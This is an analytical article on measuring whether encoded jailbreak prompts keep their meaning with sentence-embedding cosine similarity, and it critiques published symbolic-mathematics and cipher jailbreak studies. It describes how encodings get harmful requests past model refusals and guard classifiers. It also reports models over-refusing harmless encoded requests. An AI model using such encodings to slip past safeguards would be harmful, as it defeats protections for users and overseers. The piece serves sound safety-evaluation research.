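# Embedding similarity as a test of whether an encoded prompt keeps its original meaning

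## Encoded prompts, embeddings and the question being tested

An encoded prompt is a request to a language model that someone has rewritten in another form, such as a cipher, a piece of code or a mathematics problem, for the model to interpret. Safety researchers study these prompts because a model that refuses a harmful request in plain English will sometimes answer the same request when it is encoded. Researchers can compare the original and encoded texts using a sentence encoder, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. They use the angle between the two embeddings as a measure of how similar the texts are. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*, Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite harmful requests as mathematics problems. They found a low similarity between the originals and the rewritten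 versions, and interpreted this as a shift in meaning.

The mathematics problems may have lost some of the original meaning, but they were supposed to carry the original requests. If the meaning had gone entirely, it is hard to see why a model would respond to them with the harmful content originally requested. So "meaning" must refer to more than one thing here, and an embedding comparison need not measure all of them.

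### Why a change of form can get past a safeguard

A deployed model often has two layers of protection. One is its own safety training. After the model has learned language from a large body of text, its developers train it further on requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. In some methods, developers use written rules only to label the examples, and the model never trains on the rules themselves. In the method that OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes, the training text also contains the rules and reasoning about them. Both kinds of training use examples, most of which are ordinary sentences, very often in English.

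The other layer is a guard, a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers for harmful content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard from the company Astroware AI, describes the guard's training data in unusual detail. The source pool held 623,336 plain records and 210,396 to which the developers had applied a fixed change of encoding, layout or spelling. The guard therefore trained on disguised text, with roughly one disguised record for every three plain ones. The developers' stated aim was to make the guard familiar with common disguises, not to teach it to decode any disguise it might encounter.

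In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the usual explanation for why models answer encoded requests they should refuse, which they call "mismatched generalization". A model's general training teaches it to read many more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand a request in a form it has never learned to refuse. With a guard, the mismatch is between two systems. The target model, which receives the prompt and answers or refuses it, may be able to read a form that the guard cannot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this shortfall the decode gap in *Blind, Not Weak*.

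Translating a request is a simple way to test how well safety training carries over to a new form. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 harmful English requests into variants across 60 languages. These were not word-for-word translations, since the method also replaced sensitive terms with others of the same type. Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, gave no harmful answers to the English originals but gave them to 13.7% of the translated variants. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rate fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. A new form can therefore weaken a refusal, but it does not do so reliably. Some models may also be less able to give harmful answers in languages they have rarely seen, because they understand less in them.

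A guard can make the opposite mistake and learn to treat a prompt's form as a sign of harm. The HaloGuard developers at first translated only the harmful half of their data, and their classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. They fixed this by translating harmless prompts as well. Unfamiliar prompts of any kind seem to be hard for guards. Young (2025) tested ten guards in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and the one with the best overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts.

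### Rule-based encodings and reformulations

Take a harmless original prompt: "How often should I water a fern?" A rule-based encoding applies a fixed procedure that anyone who knows it can run backwards exactly. Moving every letter one place along the alphabet gives:

> Ipx pgufo tipvme J xbufs b gfso?

The encoding removes none of the prompt's content. Kambhatla, Born and Sarkar (2022), in *CipherDAug*, used ciphers of this sort to make extra training data for machine translation, on the ground that a one-to-one substitution of letters preserves a text's meaning, "given the key". A reader without the key sees only nonsense words until they work it out.

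A reformulation is looser. Here a language model rewrites the request as a new problem, and no procedure leads exactly back. The fern question might become:

> The soil around a fern starts at moisture level M and dries at a steady rate r. The plant needs a level of at least m. Find the longest gap between waterings.

Anyone can read this problem, but it is not quite the question the fern's owner asked. It adds the assumption that soil dries at a steady rate, and its answer is an expression, while the owner wanted advice. Someone trying to reconstruct the original could reasonably guess "How long can I leave my fern when I go on holiday?" Encoding the question again with the same language model might also produce a rather different problem.

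Some encodings don't fit neatly into either kind. Deleting every vowel is a fixed procedure, but it turns both "water" and "waiter" into "wtr", so nobody can undo it with certainty. It is therefore not a rule-based encoding by the strict definition, although experimenters tend to test it alongside ciphers.

Encoded requests also tend to come inside a wrapper of surrounding text, such as instructions or a problem statement, which can have its own effects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, put unencoded requests inside the wrapper from their encoding tests. For two of the four models they studied, the wrapper rather than the altered characters accounted for the failure to treat harmful and harmless requests differently.

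### Embeddings and cosine similarity

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace the idea behind embeddings to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Counting how often a word occurs near each of a set of other words gives a vector, a list of numbers that defines a point in space. Words used in similar ways have vectors that point in similar directions. Modern embeddings use numbers learned by a model instead of raw counts, but they keep this property.

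A sentence encoder does this for a whole text at once. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) introduced one to make comparisons faster. BERT, an earlier language model, had to process sentences in pairs, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took nearly 50 million comparisons and about 65 hours. With one vector per sentence, encoding the sentences took about five seconds and comparing the vectors took a fraction of a second.

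The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

> cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The upper part is the dot product: multiply the matching entries and add the results. The lower part multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, where the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3):

> a · b = (3 × 4) + (4 × 3) = 24
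>
> |a| = √(9 + 16) = 5, and |b| = √(16 + 9) = 5
>
> cos(a, b) = 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

The angle is about 16 degrees. Doubling b to (8, 6) leaves the result at 0.96, because the division cancels the extra length and only direction affects the result. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to a and scores 0, while (−3, −4) points in the opposite direction and scores −1. Real embeddings have many more entries, often hundreds, but the arithmetic is the same.

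Embedding similarity works largely as hoped on ordinary sentences. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), a paper on how to check whether a transmitted message has kept its meaning, gives the example of "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today", which should score high despite sharing few words. "A dog is sleeping on the sofa" should score lower against the first sentence.

Two texts can have a high cosine without meaning the same thing. In a small worked example using counts of three neighbouring words, Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 for "digital" and "information", against 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". This contrast is sensible, since the first two words belong to computing and "cherry" belongs to baking. But 0.996 is almost the maximum, and "digital" can't replace "information" in a sentence. A trained encoder draws finer distinctions than three counts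 allow, but it still places texts by how they resemble the texts in its training, and texts can resemble each other in several ways. The same textbook distinguishes similarity from relatedness, using coffee and cup as an example of things that are related but not similar.

### Four questions in "keeps the meaning"

When someone asks whether an encoded prompt keeps the meaning of the original, they could be asking any of these:

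1. Do the two texts have similar embeddings?
2. Do they ask for the same thing?
3. Can the target model recover the original request from the encoded prompt?
4. Is the resulting answer harmful?

The fern question shows that asking for the same thing differs from having similar embeddings. Its letter-shifted copy asks for exactly the same thing by construction, yet an encoder trained on ordinary text is unlikely to place "xbufs b gfso" near "water a fern". "How often should I water a cactus?" differs from the original by one word and shares most of its subject, so an encoder would very probably score the two as close, but a person who followed the cactus answer would kill the fern. Asking for the same thing is stricter than resemblance. It means something like one answer serving for both texts, and by that standard the word problem about soil moisture is a doubtful case.

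Recoverability, the subject of the third question, depends on both the text and the model reading it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues checked whether their four models, all with seven or eight billion parameters, could decode the encodings used in the tests. None could decode a common binary-to-text encoding. Three decoded text in a bold mathematical alphabet perfectly, but the fourth, Mistral-7B, could not decode it at all. These models are small, and larger ones may well decode more, but embedding comparisons would still have a problem in principle because the sentence encoder computes its score from the two texts alone. The score is the same whichever target model receives the prompt, even though recoverability varies between models.

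It can also differ between a target model and the guard in front of it. Even for the guard alone, *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between failing to represent the harmful content and representing it but still returning "safe".

Recovering the original meaning does not determine how a model will answer. A model given the soil problem could reply that the longest gap is (M − m)/r, which is correct but no use to someone watering a plant, or it could understand the request and refuse. In tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B could decode text written in look-alike characters, yet it refused 99% of harmless requests in that form, compared with 10% of the same requests in plain text. It might well have refused a question about ferns too. Mistral-7B refused every request in the bold alphabet, harmful or harmless, because it could not read any of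 them, so it would have looked perfectly safe in a test that used only harmful requests.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A stated judge, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model, decides which answers are harmful. Results vary widely. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), three simple obfuscation methods (two encodings and vowel deletion) had an average success rate of only 1.3% against five open models. Vowel deletion had the highest rate, at 3.5%, perhaps because a small model can still partly decode the text. By contrast, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that obfuscation drew harmful answers from all seven models tested and ranked it among the most consistently effective attacks. Differences in the models and encodings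 used could explain much of this disagreement.

The choice of judge can affect the measured attack success rate as much as the choice of model. In the same evaluation, attack success rates under a rule-based judge were 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Under a judge that assessed the content of the answers, they were 17.2% and 18.4%, which reduced the gap between the models from 24 percentage points to 1.2.

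An embedding comparison directly measures only the first of the four things. Each of the others needs an argument or further evidence. With a rule-based encoding, the rule guarantees that the two texts ask for the same thing, whatever the cosine. With a reformulation, someone has to compare the two requests. To learn whether a particular model can recover the original, one can ask that model to restate it, and to learn whether the answer is harmful, a judge has to examine the answer. The cosine between the fern question and its letter-shifted copy can be low whether a model decodes the copy perfectly or cannot read any of it.

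## How a sentence encoder scores an encoded prompt, and where the score goes wrong

The most common type of sentence encoder makes an embedding in four steps. It splits the text into small units called tokens, computes a vector for each token, averages the vectors, and scales the result to length 1. Rewriting a request in another form can lower its similarity to the original at any of the first three steps, often for reasons that have little to do with what it asks for.

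Hugging Face's encoder *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* is a good example because it is small and its documentation covers both its training data and its limits. It turns text of any length into 384 numbers. The introductory example from Sentence Transformers, a software library for running such encoders, turns the sentences "The weather is lovely today", "It's so sunny outside!" and "He drove to the stadium" into three rows of 384 numbers.

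### Splitting the text into tokens

A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of pieces, which includes common words, parts of words, single letters and punctuation marks. The tokeniser in all-MiniLM-L6-v2 starts at the beginning of each word, takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches, and repeats from where that piece ends. A common word such as "water" should become a single token. Each piece has a starting vector, which the model learned from the many texts containing it, so the vector for "water" already carries information about how people use the word.

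In the letter-shifted copy of the fern question, "water" becomes "xbufs". The tokeniser's vocabulary is unlikely to contain that string, so it has to be built from fragments, perhaps "x", "bu" and "fs". The starting vectors of these fragments come from unrelated words that contain the same letters. Shifting the letters by two places instead of one would give "ycvgt" and a different set of fragments, so even if an encoder's training data included some cipher text, little of what it learned from one cipher would apply to the next.

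Fragments also tend to make a text longer in tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) studied how much text can be recovered from embeddings, using leaked passwords of three strengths. The easy ones, mostly a name or word followed by digits, averaged 3.5 tokens, and the hard ones averaged 11.2. Hard passwords also have more characters, so unfamiliar spelling probably explains only part of the difference.

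The tokeniser can also discard information. The model underneath all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is "uncased", so its tokeniser converts capitals to small letters, and "Polish" and "polish" become the same token. This loses little meaning in ordinary English, but it loses more in the soil-moisture version of the fern question, where M is the starting moisture level and m is the lowest level the plant can tolerate. After lower-casing, both have the same name. Some binary-to-text encodings use capital and small letters for different values, so nobody could reliably decode the lower-cased text. A target model that keeps the capitals may still interpret the same prompt correctly.

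Characters outside the vocabulary cause a more extreme loss. A tokeniser of this type normally replaces any word containing such a character with a single "unknown" token. Suppose someone writes "How often should I water a fern?" and "When does the last train leave today?" in a decorative alphabet that the vocabulary lacks. Each question has seven words, so each becomes seven unknown tokens and a question mark. Their embeddings are then identical, with a cosine of 1, although a target model that can decode the alphabet would receive two different questions.

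### Cutting off long prompts

Hugging Face describes the encoder as suitable for sentences and short paragraphs. By default, it drops everything after the first 256 word pieces. Its training on sentence pairs used a limit of 128 tokens, so a 200-token prompt fits within the default limit but is longer than any input in that training.

A few hundred tokens is short for an encoded prompt with instructions around it, and ciphertext takes more tokens per word than ordinary text. If each ciphertext word breaks into three tokens, the encoder reaches its limit after about 85 words.

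The effect of the cut depends on where the request is. If a wrapper of 300 tokens comes first, the encoder receives none of the request, and replacing the fern question with the train question would not change the embedding. If the request comes first, the cut removes only part of the wrapper and may raise the similarity to the original. The target model, which can often accept far longer texts, receives the whole prompt in both cases. A low cosine for long prompts is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report how many tokens the prompts had and how many the encoder used.

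### Averaging the token vectors, and how a wrapper dilutes a request

The remaining tokens pass through six layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens, so the word "bank" gets one vector in a text about rivers and another in a text about loans. The encoder then averages the final vectors, a step called pooling. The documentation of Wolfram's *MiniLM V2 Text Feature Extractor* describes the embedding as the "normalized average of all non-padded token representations". The average leaves out padding, which is blank tokens that make the texts in a batch the same length.

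Normalising divides the average by its length, giving a vector of length 1. For two such vectors, the cosine equals the dot product, and the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine. According to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, all three measures work with encoders that produce vectors of length 1. They rank texts in the same order of similarity, so a researcher who doubts a cosine result will learn nothing new by switching to distance.

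Pooling gives every token vector the same weight, however important the token is to the request. A request inside a long wrapper therefore makes up only a small part of the average. The following idealised calculation illustrates how large the effect can be.

Take a request of 20 tokens whose average vector is r, and a wrapper of 70 tokens whose average vector is w. Suppose that r and w both have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the wrapper doesn't alter the vectors of the request tokens. The embedding of the original prompt is then r. The average for the wrapped prompt is:

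> e = (20r + 70w) / 90

Since r and w are at right angles, the dot product of r with 20r + 70w is 20, and by Pythagoras the length of 20r + 70w is √(20² + 70²). The 90 cancels, which leaves:

> cos(r, e) = 20 / √(20² + 70²) = 20 / 72.8 ≈ 0.27

The wrapped prompt still contains all 20 tokens of the request in plain language, yet the cosine has fallen from 1 to 0.27. It would be 0.71 with a 20-token wrapper and 0.11 with a 180-token wrapper.

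Real prompts don't satisfy these assumptions. The encoder's layers mix information between the request and the wrapper, and two pieces of English prose rarely have averages at right angles. If the cosine between r and w were 0.5 instead of 0, the wrapped prompt would score 0.67. The calculation can't predict the score of any particular prompt, but it shows that a wrapper alone could cause a large drop.

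The same arithmetic can make unrelated requests look alike. Put the fern question and the train question into the same 70-token wrapper, and suppose that each question has 20 tokens and that their average vectors are at right angles to each other and to w. The dot product of the two sums is then 70², because only the wrapper parts overlap:

> cos(wrapped fern, wrapped train) = 70² / (20² + 70²) = 4900 / 5300 ≈ 0.92

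The wrapped fern question has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the plain fern question and 0.92 with a wrapped question about trains. A researcher who treated similarity as sameness of meaning would wrongly match the wrapped fern question with the one about trains.

### What contrastive training rewards

The layers got their final settings from training on pairs of texts. The method is contrastive: the encoder receives one text from a pair and has to pick out its true partner from a set of other texts. In all-MiniLM-L6-v2's training, each batch held 1,024 pairs, so every text had one right partner and 1,023 wrong ones. The developers computed the cosine for each possible match and applied a loss of this general form, where b is the true partner of a, and the sum runs over all the candidates in the batch:

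> loss = −log [ exp(s × cos(a, b)) / Σ exp(s × cos(a, bⱼ)) ]

The constant s controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. Suppose s = 5 and there are three candidates: the true partner, with a cosine of 0.8, and two others, with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. The exponentials of s times each cosine are 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, so the true partner gets a share of 54.6 / 60.7, or about 0.90, and the loss is 0.11. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the loss, which can happen by moving true partners closer together or moving the other candidates away from them.

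The loss depends only on the differences between cosines. Adding 0.1 to all three leaves the share at 0.90, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Training therefore doesn't give a cosine of, say, 0.4 any fixed meaning, and encoders differ in the scores they typically produce.

The training pairs determine what the encoder learns to treat as similar. Hugging Face lists about 1.17 billion of them. Reddit comments account for 62%, and another 18% match scientific papers with papers they cite, or titles with abstracts. Most of the rest match questions with answers or with other versions of the same question. About 0.1% come from a code search dataset. These shares don't describe the training run, because the developers sampled some datasets more heavily than others. The run lasted 100,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or about 102 million pairs, less than a tenth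 of the total.

Many of these partners are related without meaning the same thing. For example, the question "How often should I water a fern?" and its answer, "About twice a week in summer", would make a good training pair, and an encoder that placed them close together would be working as its developers intended.

No dataset in the list pairs a request with its ciphertext or with a word problem made from it, so the data did not directly train the encoder to place an original prompt near its encoded version. Mathematical notation probably does occur in the scientific papers and in posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, but it is usually paired with more mathematical text. This suggests that the encoder would place the soil-moisture problem nearer to other problems about rates than to advice on houseplants. The encoder may do somewhat better with prompts encoded as code,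 because code search data normally pair a piece of code with a description in words. These are inferences from the training list, and the measured result could differ for a particular prompt, especially one that keeps words like "soil" and "fern".

### Low scores without any loss of information

The letter-shifted fern question keeps its meaning because the shift can be reversed exactly. A low score for it would reflect only its unfamiliar fragments and the lack of pairs of plain and letter-shifted text in the encoder's training.

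Translation is a more familiar example. A German version of the fern question asks for the same advice, but an encoder trained mostly on English pairs has had little training in placing the two versions close together. Sentence Transformers lists separate multilingual models, designed to give the same text similar embeddings in different languages. Switching from an English encoder to one of these could raise the cosine a great deal, even though neither text changes. In principle, a developer could get the same result for the letter-shift cipher by training an encoder on pairs of plain and shifted sentences.

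A low cosine may still accompany a real change in meaning. The soil-moisture problem isn't quite the same request as the fern question, and that difference could contribute to a low score. The mathematical vocabulary, single-letter symbols and extra length could also contribute. Because the cosine combines all of these effects in one number, it can't show how much of the drop came from the change in the request.

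### High scores despite a change of meaning

Errors in the other direction are easiest to see when a text changes very little. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) give an example using SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. They took a 44-word sentence from US federal regulations, in which additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The version that reverses the meaning scored higher than the one that roughly keeps it, perhaps because "not" adds one word and "very well" adds two.

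Kersting and colleagues also ran a much larger test on pairs of neighbouring sentences from the regulations. A language model rewrote the second sentence of each pair, either changing the wording slightly or contradicting or distorting the meaning. One of the methods they compared found the closest pair in the regulations and judged the rewritten pair by its cosine distance from it. They set the thresholds so that the method left about half the cases undecided. Among the cases it decided, it missed 1,185 of 4,751 pairs whose meaning had changed, about a quarter, and wrongly flagged only 6 of 10,606 pairs whose meaning had not. The first sentence of every pair stayed the same, so the altered pairs always had much in common with the originals. Kersting and colleagues relate the misses to how poorly cosine distance handles negation inside a longer text.

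Changes to numbers may be just as hard to detect. SONAR has a decoder that turns embeddings back into sentences. Kersting and colleagues added a little random noise to the embedding of a sentence about costs, then decoded it. The wording came back almost unchanged, but a range of $7.7 million to $87 million became $77 million to $87 million in several of the ten trials, and $7,700 to $8,700 in one. Sentences with very different amounts can evidently have similar embeddings. If the fern's owner had asked about 1 ml of plant food and the encoded prompt said 10 ml, the cosine might still be high.

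Short sentences with opposite meanings can also score as similar. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to compare "This movie is so good" with altered versions. Changing "good" to "bad" gave a cosine similarity of 0.90, and changing it to "tasty" gave 0.89. They blame training methods that teach a model to predict words or sentences from the surrounding text. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so this training gives them similar vectors. Contrastive training that uses random texts as mismatches may not help much, since a random text is far more likely to be about another subject than to contradict the original.

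Developers can make an encoder more sensitive to a particular kind of opposite. Herel and colleagues built one by averaging vectors from seven classifiers, each trained on labelled examples of a task such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. It gave "good" and "bad" a cosine of 0.63, and "good" and "tasty" 0.95. The improvement depended on the choice of tasks, and adding more classifiers made the encoder perform worse on pairs that people had already judged. As an example, they note that a classifier that separates formal English from slang does not need to keep "good" and "bad" apart. An encoder that handles film reviews well could still give a high similarity score when "fern" is changed to "cactus".

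*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) used human ratings to study how high the cosine between two texts must be before people agree that they mean the same. It examined two attacks that replace words in a text with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. In one film review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Both attacks had checks meant to reject changes of meaning, and one of the checks compared sentence embeddings. Judges read each original beside its altered version and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with 4 meaning "agree". The average ratings were 3.28 for one attack and 2.70 for the other.

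Morris and colleagues then tried stricter minimum cosines of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with 100 altered texts at each level and ten judges for each text. The judges agreed, on average, that the texts kept their meaning when the minimum was 0.98. When the researchers combined this minimum with a stricter check on individual words and a grammar checker, the share of texts on which the attack could fool the classifier fell by at least 71 percentage points in each of the five datasets.

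On one set of film reviews, the sentence check limited the attack less than the word check did. The attack fooled the classifier on 10.6% of texts with every check in place, 28.7% without the sentence check, and 52.9% without the word check. The 0.98 limit also came from a particular encoder, and from altered texts that kept most of their words and whose individual replacements had already passed a test. It would make a poor standard for encoded prompts, because a perfectly reversible cipher would almost certainly fail it, while the negated grant sentence scored 0.98 in SONAR. The agreement among the judges was also not very strong. At the chosen limit, an average of 5.6 out of ten picked the same point on the five-point scale.

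Morris and colleagues warn that judges asked how "similar" two sentences are tend to give high ratings to sentences that share many words, even if the meanings differ, so they asked about preserved meaning instead. The STS Benchmark, the standard test for sentence encoders, compares encoder scores with human ratings of similarity, so an encoder can do well on it without reliably detecting whether two texts contain the same request.

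Herel and colleagues repeated this kind of check with five annotators and found an even larger gap in one case. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, an attack that used the Universal Sentence Encoder to screen its changes fooled the classifier on 90.5% of texts. The estimated rate was 7.2% when they counted only successes in which the annotators also found the meanings similar. The estimate is based on 100 annotated examples, and the reviews were by far the longest texts in the study. Long texts give an attack more words to replace, and averaging may help hide the replacements, but the experiment didn't separate these two explanations.

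Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) found in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* that even unreadable text can score high, because its embedding can be close to that of a readable query.

### What an embedding can retain when the cosine is low

The cosine between two embeddings is a single number, while each embedding from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 384. A great deal of information can be present in the longer list without affecting the cosine. A small made-up example shows how far this can go. Suppose that an encoder gave three plain questions these two-number embeddings, and gave their encoded versions the same vectors turned through a right angle:

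| Question | Original prompt | Encoded prompt | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Cactus | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Train | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

Each encoded prompt has a cosine of 0 with its own original, but anyone who knew about the turn could reverse it and identify all three questions without error. Similarly, in the wrapper calculation, someone who knows w and the two lengths can find the scale of the embedding, subtract the wrapper's part and recover the direction of r, even though the cosine was only 0.27. Real encoders are much less tidy, so experiments are needed to find out whether their embeddings hold such information.

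Experiments on reconstructing text from embeddings provide some evidence. In the leading method, Vec2Text, one model makes a first guess at the text from its embedding, and the encoder embeds that guess. A second model receives both embeddings, their difference and the text of the guess, then writes a corrected version. The embedding and correction steps repeat, with the aim of bringing each new embedding closer to the target. The method requires access to the encoder but not to its internal workings.

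Seputis and Langerak reproduced the main result using the encoder GTR-base and passages of 32 tokens. With 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidate texts, the method recovered 94% of the passages exactly, compared with 92% in the original study. Before any correction, the embeddings of the first guesses had an average cosine of 0.91 with the targets, but none of the guesses was exactly right. After 50 rounds without the wider search, the average cosine was 0.99 and 59% were exact. The precise wording could therefore be recovered from the embedding, but it depended on differences that barely affect the cosine.

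Passwords resemble ciphertext more than ordinary passages do, since many have little meaning as language. Seputis and Langerak recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones exactly from the embeddings of an OpenAI encoder, using a method that had not been trained on passwords. The corresponding method for GTR-base recovered none. Easy passwords often contain names and words that a language model could partly guess, so the result for hard passwords is more relevant to ciphers. That recovery rate is low, but a random-looking string offers little to guess from, so the embedding must have supplied most of the information in the successful cases.

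Seputis and Langerak also rounded the numbers in the embeddings to eight bits each. On a collection of arguments called ArguAna, this cut the reconstruction score from 59.1 to 19.0, where 100 is a perfect match, but search quality stayed at 0.281. Search finds texts with nearby embeddings, so the fine detail needed to recover exact words seems to barely affect which texts have similar embeddings. Looking only at cosines would therefore miss most of that detail.

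Reconstruction also has limits. For passages cut to 81 tokens, even the wider search recovered only 8.1% exactly from the OpenAI encoder's embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested three encoders on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. Recovery rates were highest for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, at 47.4% for instructions on health topics, 24.5% for general instructions and 9.8% for short pieces of code. The other two encoders gave 6.0% and 7.0% for code. Recovery of the general instructions also fell when a language model had reworded them, from 24.5% to 19.8% for the OpenAI encoder.

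Some of these successes may come more from guessing than from the embedding. Many health questions begin in standard ways, such as "What are the symptoms of", and a model trained on English web text could complete a fair number of them from a few hints. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the method with shuffled embeddings or without embeddings, so they don't know how much the embeddings contributed. The lower rates for code could mean that code embeddings hold less detail, or that a model trained on web passages is bad at writing code.

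Neither team tested encoded prompts. A perfect reconstruction of one would return the encoded text, not the original. If the encoding was rule-based, someone with the key could then decode that text, so the embedding would have held the whole request despite its low cosine similarity to the original's embedding. If the request had been reformulated as a word problem, they would recover the word problem but still have to work out what the original writer wanted. The target model doesn't use the sentence encoder's embedding, since it computes its own internal vectors from the prompt. Reconstruction also can't restore what never reached the embedding, so if the tokeniser dropped the capitals, or the request came after the 256th word piece, the only way to recover them is to guess.

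## What published comparisons of original and encoded prompts found

The argument that encoding shifts a prompt's meaning began with a measurement by Bethany and colleagues. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each of 120 questions about harmful behaviour as a mathematics problem. They then embedded the originals and the problems with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.2705. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the embeddings, the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters.

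The comparison was meant to explain why the encoded prompts drew harmful answers in 73.6% of cases on average, when the original questions did so in about 1%. Success rates for the encoded prompts ranged from 65.8% to 87.5% across 13 tests, which covered eleven models, two of them under two safety settings each. A classifier judged the answers and agreed with human judgments on 87 of 100 sampled responses.

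### What went into the embeddings

The target models received the same wrapper of about 65 words before each mathematics problem. Bethany and colleagues don't say whether they embedded the wrapper along with the problem. They say they compared the original prompts with their "mathematical encodings", which suggests they embedded only the problem. But the label for an encoded prompt in their appendix covers the wrapper too.

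This matters because the original prompts are short, with 5 to 13 words in the printed examples. In the idealised calculation with a 20-token request and a 70-token wrapper, the cosine fell to 0.27 even though the request stayed in plain language. The match with the measured figure is a coincidence, but dilution alone could evidently produce a score this low.

Leaving out the wrapper would help only partly, because the printed problems share much stock mathematical wording, which dilutes a request in the same way. They are also longer than the encoder's default limit of 256 word pieces, so the encoder dropped the end of problems like these unless Bethany and colleagues changed that setting. The truncation probably had little effect, because the printed problems name the main action of the request near the start, in plain English. The average cosine was low even though a person can often see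 what such a problem is about.

### From a low cosine to a shift in meaning

Bethany and colleagues concluded that the encoding "fundamentally alters its representation in the LLM's understanding", enough to get past safety filters, while the essential information survives. This conclusion contains several claims, and the embeddings bear on them very unequally:

| Claim | Evidence offered | Support from the embeddings |
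|---|---|---|
| The encoder places the two kinds of prompt apart | The mean cosine and the plot | Yes, though without scores for unrelated texts it is hard to say how far apart |
| The encoding changed the meaning | The same | Only if format, length and vocabulary don't explain the low score |
| The target models represent the two prompts differently | The same | None, because the embeddings come from another model |
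| This difference lets the prompts past safeguards | Low similarity alongside high success | None, because a change of format could cause both |
| The essential information survives | Harmful answers to the encoded prompts | None, because this claim rests on the answers |

The inference from the sentence encoder to the target models is the weakest step. A change in the encoder's output does not measure anything inside GPT-4o. The target models presumably represent a plain question and a mathematics problem differently, since the texts are different, but that difference may or may not affect refusal.

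The causal claim also lacks a suitable comparison. Each of the 120 encoded prompts has a cosine and a record of success or failure on every model, so Bethany and colleagues could have checked whether the least similar prompts succeeded most often, but they report only the average. The prompts and their cosines were the same for every target model, yet success rates differed by more than 20 percentage points between models, so something other than similarity must explain that difference.

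The judge's results are better evidence that the essential information survived. The judge is a classifier that counts an answer as harmful only if it relates directly to the original request, so a model that gave such an answer must have picked up at least the subject, though perhaps not the exact request. If the success rate shows that the encoding preserved much of the request, the low cosine can't show that this content was lost, and the "shift" must be mostly in vocabulary, genre or style.

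### Similarity and success across several encodings

A better test would compare encodings with different similarities and see which succeed more often. Husain (2025), in *Alphabet Index Mapping*, attempted this with six encodings that follow fixed rules. The hypothesis was that lower similarity goes with higher success, as long as the target model can still decode the prompt. (The abstract states this the wrong way round, but the introduction has it right.)

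Husain embedded 520 harmful requests and their encoded versions with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Reordering the words gave a mean cosine similarity of 0.88, and two ways of reversing letters gave 0.76 and 0.75. Three numerical encodings, two of which added a reordering step, gave 0.69, 0.68 and 0.68.

Husain then tried the numerical encodings on GPT-4 with 50 of the requests. The simplest one succeeded on 47 (94%). Of the two with a mean cosine of 0.68, one also succeeded on 47 and the other on 38 (76%), so their success rates differed by 18 percentage points with no visible difference in similarity. Husain measured both similarity and success only for the numerical encodings.

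Husain accepts that dissimilarity isn't the only factor and suggests that the less successful encoding was harder to decode. This explanation doesn't fit the failures very well, because Husain classified all 12 failures of that encoding as refusals and all three failures of the more successful one as decoding errors. A refusal doesn't prove that the model decoded the prompt, since it may have refused the text only because it looked suspicious, but it isn't evidence that the prompt was hard to decode either.

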